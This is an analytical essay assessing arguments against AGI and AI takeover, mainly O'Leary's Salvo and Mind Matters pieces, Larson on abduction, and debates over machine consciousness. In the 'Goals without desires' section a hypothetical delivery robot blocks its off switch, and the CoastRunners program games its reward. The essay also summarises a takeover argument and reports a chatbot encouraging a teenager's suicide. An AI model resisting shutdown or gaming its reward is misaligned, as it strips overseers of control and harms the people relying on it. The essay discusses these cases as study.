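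No method is therefore best for every problem, and a method beats blind search only on problems that suit it. But this doesn't mean that a person must have fitted the method to the problem. The average gives equal weight to every arrangement, and most arrangements have no pattern, whereas real problems usually do. For example, good designs for a wing tend to resemble other good designs, so a program that keeps its best attempts and varies them slightly can do well on many engineering problems. Dembski can still ask why the world has such patterns, but that question is about the universe, not the limits of software. The theorems also apply to human searchers, so they can't show that people have a source of information that programs lack.

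"Information" is ambiguous here as well. In Chaitin's field, the information in a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program with no input can't print a text containing much more information than the program itself, so in this sense O'Leary has a point. But this measure can't be used to judge whether a machine can discover anything worth knowing. A long series of coin tosses produces a great deal of information. The proof of a famous conjecture contains very little, because a short program that tried every possible proof in turn would eventually print it.

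In her second Salvo column, O'Leary argues that human language is "simply outside the range of what computer algorithms can do". She draws on the programmer Brendan Dixon, who observed that chess and Go have fixed rules and hide nothing from the players, so programmers can allow for everything that might happen. Words, by contrast, are vague. Language models learn patterns of use, including vague uses, from enormous amounts of text. Vagueness would be a serious problem if programmers instead had to write a rule for every use of every word.

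Marks was more careful four years later. He wrote that AI could not see the joke in a headline such as "Kids Make Nutritious Snacks", but answered "Maybe" to his own question of whether future systems would get around ambiguity. He also allowed that common sense "may be algorithmic", but insisted that a machine would never understand why its decisions made sense. O'Leary's stronger claim was already doubtful by then, and the abilities of chatbots over the next few years showed it was false as a claim about performance.

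### Larson and abduction

Erik Larson, a computer scientist who founded two AI companies with money from the US military's research agency, has a more substantial argument. He made it in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a book from Harvard University Press, and explained it on the center's podcast, in Mind Matters' *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation*. It concerns three types of inference:

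- **Deduction** draws out what the premises already guarantee. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal.
- **Induction** generalises from cases. Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, and is wrong about Australia.
- **Abduction** goes from a surprising fact to a plausible explanation. In an example from Marks's book, a hotel guest finds the grass wet and supposes that it has rained. The driveway is dry, so perhaps it was a sprinkler. Then the guest notices that only the nearest patch is wet, and that a large horse is grazing close by.

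Larson says that early AI relied on deduction from hand-written rules, and since about 2000 the field has relied on induction from huge amounts of data. Induction works badly on anything new, whereas holding a conversation or going out to buy milk takes constant small guesses about what is going on. This guessing is called abduction, and "nobody has a clue" how to program it.

If this is right, existing methods won't produce general intelligence, but that doesn't rule out other methods. Larson told the podcast that he had no very strong views about what the mind is, but thought there was a "principled reason" for the failures so far. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, notes that Larson explicitly argues against the belief that human-level AI is inevitable, not the belief that it is possible, and complains that readers can easily lose sight of the difference.

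His claim that nobody can program abduction was also too broad. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, point out that programs for medical diagnosis can already work out the most probable explanation of a set of symptoms. They use Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of a hypothesis *h* given the evidence *e* is proportional to two things multiplied together:

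P(*h* | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*)

Suppose that rain is three times as likely as a sprinkler before the guest looks around, but that a wet lawn beside a dry driveway is thirty times as likely with a sprinkler as with rain. The sprinkler is then ten times as likely as rain. A computer can do this calculation easily once someone has listed the hypotheses. Coming up with a hypothesis like the horse is the hard part, and Larson had a point about that in 2021.

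In a review for Mind Matters (2021), Dembski called the book "far and away the best refutation" of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and he later wrote a series of posts about it. One of them, *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, extends Larson's point about present methods into a prediction about future ones. Dembski reasons that the same data always fit more than one explanation. That is true, but people face the same difficulty and still manage to choose an explanation.

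The Mind Matters write-up of the interview, *Did Alan Turing's Change of Heart Set AI on the Wrong Path?*, keeps Larson's disclaimer about the mind but leaves out his remark that there had been "some token progress" on abduction. But the site has also published a biophysicist's rebuttal of Larson's doubts that AI could handle proteins with no fixed shape.

Larson had made one easily checked prediction. He told the podcast that a machine could not work out what to say next by ingesting a million earlier conversations: "That just won't work." The method worked well enough to change his mind about what the technology could do. In *After AI*, a 2026 post, he acknowledges a "quantum jump" in ability and says that a model had "impressively" answered the hard language questions from his book. He is still disappointed because he thinks the advance came from data and computing power and taught researchers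 nothing about human intelligence.

Larson now puts more weight on grounding, the question of how a word such as "cup" comes to refer to an actual cup. In *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now*, Larson (2026) argues that models learn from records of other people's contact with the world and have no such contact of their own. For instance, he expects them to do worse when an object is balanced in an unusual way. He also says this is why self-driving cars don't work, but driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in American cities for years.

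Floridi and colleagues make a similar argument about abduction. They report that language models come close to human scores on tests of choosing the best explanation for a story, but argue that the models are only reproducing patterns of explanation in human writing and can't check their guesses against reality unless someone connects them to another system. Even if they are right about how the models get their answers, that sets no obvious limit on how good the answers can be, particularly since developers now routinely connect models to tools that check their work.

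### Machine proofs and the limits of test scores

Marks used mathematicians as examples of genius, so mathematics is a good test of his claims about creativity. He wrote that all proofs are algorithmic because each step follows from earlier ones, but he did not treat finding a new idea for a proof as algorithmic. He also wrote that "being creative means rejecting consensus," and he thought AI could not do this because it is limited by its algorithms and data.

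AI systems nevertheless proved some famous conjectures in 2026. Marks could still credit the people who trained the systems. But if training a model in general skills earns people credit for a proof that none of them had thought of, then the claim that machines are not creative no longer predicts anything about what machines will do.

Success of this kind doesn't prove that everything people do is computable. It also doesn't show whether a machine can taste a lemon, and no test score could, because a proof is equally correct with or without any experience behind it.

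## From "no conscious self" to "no AI takeover"

O'Leary has an argument of her own for why AI will not take over the world, and it needs no theorem about algorithms. She spreads it over her second and third Salvo columns, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a conscious self can know things or have goals.
2. Nobody has a scientific account of consciousness, so nobody can build a conscious machine.
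3. AI will therefore have no goals of its own.
4. Without goals of its own, AI will not take over the world.

O'Leary connects consciousness to goals in the third Salvo column, from spring 2019, where she writes, "Lacking a conscious self, an entity could not have a personal goal at all." Mind Matters' *I spy AI. And AI spies on me…* credits the column to her by name.

### Making what nobody can explain

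O'Leary begins with the word "know", arguing in the second Salvo column that knowledge, in the usual sense, requires a self who is aware of it. She quotes Egnor's remark that a computer doesn't know code from a ham sandwich. In that sense computers know nothing, but this only determines how we describe what they do, and a satnav can find the way home whether or not we say it knows the way.

She says there that it is "a tough question" whether a very sophisticated machine could develop a self, because there is no generally accepted theory of consciousness. By the third column she concludes that AI will not become conscious, because nobody knows what consciousness is, let alone how to produce it.

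She is right that there is no accepted theory of consciousness, but people often make things before they can explain them. In her later Mind Matters article *Why are there 350 different theories of consciousness?*, she asks the physicist Rob Sheldon whether consciousness is a fit subject for science. He replies that the problem is badly defined, and compares the theories to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. By then, people had been lighting fires for hundreds of thousands of years without a correct theory of burning. Her first column has a modern example. In it, the AI researcher Ali Rahimi complains that some algorithms work and others don't, and that his colleagues don't know why.

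The 350 theories come from *What 350 different theories of consciousness reveal about reality* (Kuhn, 2025), an article by the broadcaster Robert Lawrence Kuhn. He says that there is no consensus on what consciousness is and "perhaps no clue". In a passage that O'Leary quotes, he adds that the theory people favour determines whether they think AI can be conscious. If nobody knows which theory is right, nobody can yet dismiss those that allow for conscious machines. O'Leary complains that researchers only have to keep producing new "(materialist)" theories, but in the passage she quotes, Kuhn says the theories extend to idealism, on which only mental states are real.

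She does report one argument specifically against machine consciousness. Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing, argues that if a machine could be conscious, consciousness would be everywhere, even in a cup of tea. The molecules in the tea pass through an enormous number of states, and with a suitable codebook someone could read those states as the steps of any program. If running the right program is enough for consciousness, the tea is conscious. The usual reply is that a computer would have taken different steps given different input, whereas the codebook fits only what the tea happened to do. Philosophers still disagree about whether that reply works.

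In 2024 Mind Matters published a more careful version of O'Leary's second step in response to a prediction by Kurzweil. It suggested that sending people to Pluto may be only a practical problem, but that the nature of the universe probably prevents anyone from building a time machine, and that conscious AI might be like the time machine. That is possible, but physicists base their doubts about time machines on well-tested theories, and there is no such theory of consciousness. The reply also addressed conscious AI, although Kurzweil's prediction was about human-level AI.

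### Doubts that don't depend on a soul

Some scientists with no sympathy for intelligent design share O'Leary's doubts about conscious machines. One is the neuroscientist Anil Seth, whose *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* disputes the assumption that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Computers keep software and hardware apart, so the same program can run on many machines, but Seth sees no such division in the brain. Some neurons, for instance, apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, and a silicon part that did exactly the same job would need a metabolism too. Living tissue also can't pause indefinitely, whereas an algorithm stays the same whether a step takes a microsecond or a million years.

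He adds that simulating a thing does not usually produce it; a simulated rainstorm, for example, makes nothing wet. A simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a computation, which is the point in dispute. Seth suspects that consciousness arises from the brain's work of keeping the body alive, a view he also defends in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He says he has no conclusive argument for it and that most of his colleagues don't hold it.

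Unlike O'Leary, he does not rule out artificial consciousness altogether, though he worries more about lab-grown brain tissue than about chatbots. He is dismissive of the idea of an immaterial soul, and he lists human exceptionalism, the Bradley Center's founding belief, among the biases that lead people to see consciousness in machines. O'Leary quotes him in her article on the 350 theories, but only as an example of a materialist who expects to work it all out one day.

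In October 2026 Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published a stronger statement in *Nature*. They concluded that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious "no matter how intelligent it is" and that researchers should assume it isn't conscious. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they define intelligence as performing functions of any kind. Anything a machine did would then count only as more intelligence, however closely it resembled what goes with consciousness in people, so no experiment could count in favour of machine consciousness. He also finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness depends on biology while planning and imagination don't.

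Other experts think conscious AI may be close. Schwitzgebel was one of nineteen researchers who found "no obvious technological barriers" to it under a wide range of mainstream theories of consciousness. In *AI and Consciousness* (2025), he argues that both camps include leading figures, so neither is likely to have missed something simple.

Chatbots' statements about themselves won't settle whether they are conscious. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* quotes Hofstadter with approval. He points out that the models were trained on thousands of stories about conscious robots, and he finds what they write on the subject empty.

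It is therefore reasonable for O'Leary to doubt that AI can be conscious, though not to be certain that it can't. But the *Nature* article doesn't support the rest of her argument, because it allows that an unconscious machine could have any level of intelligence.

### Goals without desires

A "personal goal" can mean something that someone feels a desire for, or a result that a system's actions tend to bring about even when circumstances change. A chess program has no desire to win, as far as anyone knows, but it gives up its queen when that leads to checkmate and changes its plan when its opponent does. An opponent who assumes it has no goal in the second sense will probably lose.

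Engineers can define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning feelings. A program may give each possible outcome *o* a value V(*o*), estimate how likely each outcome is after an action *a*, and take the action with the highest total:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Suppose a delivery robot gives a value of 1 to the parcel's arrival and 0 to anything else, and there is a one in ten chance that a supervisor will switch it off on the way. If it carries on as normal, its expected score is 0.9. If it can block the switch and is then certain to arrive, its score is 1, so it blocks the switch. It does so because this helps with the delivery, as it would with many other tasks, even though the robot has no fear of being switched off and nobody programmed it to resist.

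*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the best-known recent argument for an AI catastrophe. They argue that training will produce very capable systems with aims that nobody intended, and that these systems will use the world's resources for those aims. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if the systems don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". Each premise is open to dispute. Developers may learn to train systems that accept being switched off, and a system may be too weak to overcome people who oppose it. But the argument doesn't assume that the machine feels anything.

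Mind Matters' *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?* (2025), part of a series reviewing the book, asks instead whether an AI could develop a mind "with its own goals and desires". It promises to show that no machine can develop a mind, even on a materialist view. Even if that is right, the delivery robot could still block its off switch. O'Leary's first Salvo column described the problem better, quoting the engineer Michael I. Jordan, who listed systems that "formulate and pursue long-term goals" among the unsolved problems of AI. He treated this as an engineering problem and did not suggest that a machine would first need a self.

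Consciousness is still indirectly relevant to the danger. Seth fears that people who believe an AI is conscious, rightly or wrongly, will give it rights and then hesitate to switch it off.

### Goals that come from programmers

O'Leary's best reply would be that a machine gets any goals it has from people. She writes in her second column that AI will remain "an extension of the intelligence of programmers". This is a sensible point about responsibility, since a company shouldn't be able to blame its software. But it is a weak reason to think the software is safe, because something designed entirely by people can still fail in ways they didn't want, as when a bridge falls down.

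Programmers also have less direct control over a modern AI model than engineers have over a bridge. They shape its aims by rewarding some of its outputs during training, rather than writing the aims line by line. The training may instil a slightly different aim from the one they intended, such as finishing the task by any means rather than within the rules.

In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They rewarded the program for its score, expecting that a high-scoring program would also finish the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the program scored higher on average than human players.

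This partly fits O'Leary's picture, since people chose the reward and the boat did no harm outside the game. But the researchers had wanted the program to race, and we can see that it was doing something else without knowing whether it had a self. Tracing a machine's goals back to its programmers changes the description of the danger from a machine with its own ambitions to one that carries out a human task in a way no human wanted.

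### Non-computable minds and AGI

The same gap appears in the argument that minds are not computable. Even if some process in the brain is beyond any algorithm, AGI would be impossible only if no program could match the results of that process or approximate them well enough to do the work.

Even if human minds are not computable, that alone doesn't rule out AGI. A person answers a finite number of questions in a lifetime, and for any finite list of questions and answers, some program gives exactly those answers, if only by looking them up in a table. Nobody could write the table in advance, so this doesn't show how to build AGI. But ruling AGI out would take an argument about which programs programmers can find or train.

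Seth's simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, but people can still use a forecast based on it to decide whether to take an umbrella. Much of people's mental work is like the forecast in that the result is what matters. A simulated accountant who adds up the figures correctly has produced a real total. If qualia are non-computable, a machine might lack them and still do the accounts, much as AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026 without anyone first settling whether they had experiences. Ewert's argument against runaway self-improvement is about ability, so it would limit AGI directly if it worked, but it doesn't depend on the mind being non-computable.

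### The forecasts of 2018

O'Leary's first column repeats predictions, which she attributes to "lesser lights", that AI would write high school essays in 2026, drive trucks by 2027, replace retail clerks by 2031 and write a bestseller by 2049. She took them from a PJ Media article by Phil Baker, a product developer, who cited an industry survey.

The dates match those in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The 352 people who replied were not minor figures in their field. They gave probabilities rather than firm predictions, and each date is the year by which their combined answers gave the achievement a 50% chance of happening. The question about books was whether AI could write a story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list, but the version that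 reached Salvo required the machine to exceed "the skill of a human author".

The essay forecast was too cautious, since chatbots were writing passable school essays by the end of 2022. Driverless trucks began carrying freight on a Texas motorway route in 2025, but that is well short of everything a truck driver does. The dates for the other two forecasts have not yet arrived. O'Leary never said which forecasts she expected to fail, so she can't be faulted for a wrong prediction, but her test for taking them seriously was a poor one. She asked whether anyone understood the human mind well enough to copy it, and chatbots learned to write essays without anyone having that understanding.

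### Surveillance as the real danger

Her positive thesis has held up better. In the third column, she argues that AI "greatly reduces the costs and risks of mass surveillance and manipulation", and that the danger lies in the people who use it. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people and could still watch only part of the population closely. Software that recognises faces or reads messages removes much of that labour cost.

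Her strongest examples involve this kind of automation. Amazon supplied American police with facial recognition for street cameras. Health insurers used programs that predicted the cost of people's care from their television habits, debts and online orders. A Chinese firm gained access to Zimbabwe's database of faces in return for technology that would let the government watch its citizens. Other examples have little to do with AI, such as China's campaign against T-shirts with the wrong map on them. She also repeats a prediction that China would have a full "social credit score" by 2020, covering almost every kind of activity. China instead ended up with a mix of blacklists and local schemes, although its camera surveillance was real.

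People far from her movement have reached a similar view. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* also lists surveillance among the present harms, along with wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. But the existence of one danger is not evidence against another. O'Leary's warning about surveillance is stronger if she is wrong about what AI can do. She had written that human language lies outside the range of algorithms, and a program that couldn't handle language would be little use for surveillance of conversations. Now that programs can summarise a conversation, a government can use them to read every message it intercepts.

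O'Leary has written little about AI takeover lately, judging by her Mind Matters author page, but the site has continued to publish the argument without her. Its AGI page lists pieces on the unreliability of chatbots, one on why they "in fact cannot think", and one on Richard Dawkins, who had become convinced that a chatbot was conscious. The article's summary presents this as a strong argument against a material origin of consciousness, but a materialist's mistake about a chatbot isn't evidence about where consciousness comes from.

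Mind Matters' *At tech mag* covers an October 2025 *Technology Review* essay under a headline calling Silicon Valley's belief in AGI a conspiracy theory. The essay said that AGI was "a lot like" one. The Mind Matters piece ends by noting that everything in the universe has limits. That is true, but it is no reason to think that AI's limit is at or below the human level. The copy of the piece has no visible byline, so it can't be credited to O'Leary.

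The series on Yudkowsky and Soares, which doesn't appear on her author page either, ends up close to her 2019 position. Mind Matters' *The Real Threat AI Poses to Us Is Created by Widespread Abuse* (2025) opens with the suicides of two American teenagers. One was the victim of blackmailers who used AI to make fake nude pictures, which is the kind of human abuse O'Leary had in mind. The other, according to the article, died with ChatGPT's encouragement. His case is hard to fit into O'Leary's rule that "only natural intelligence is dangerous", because the harm came from how a product behaved towards its own user, not from a blackmailer or government using it against him.
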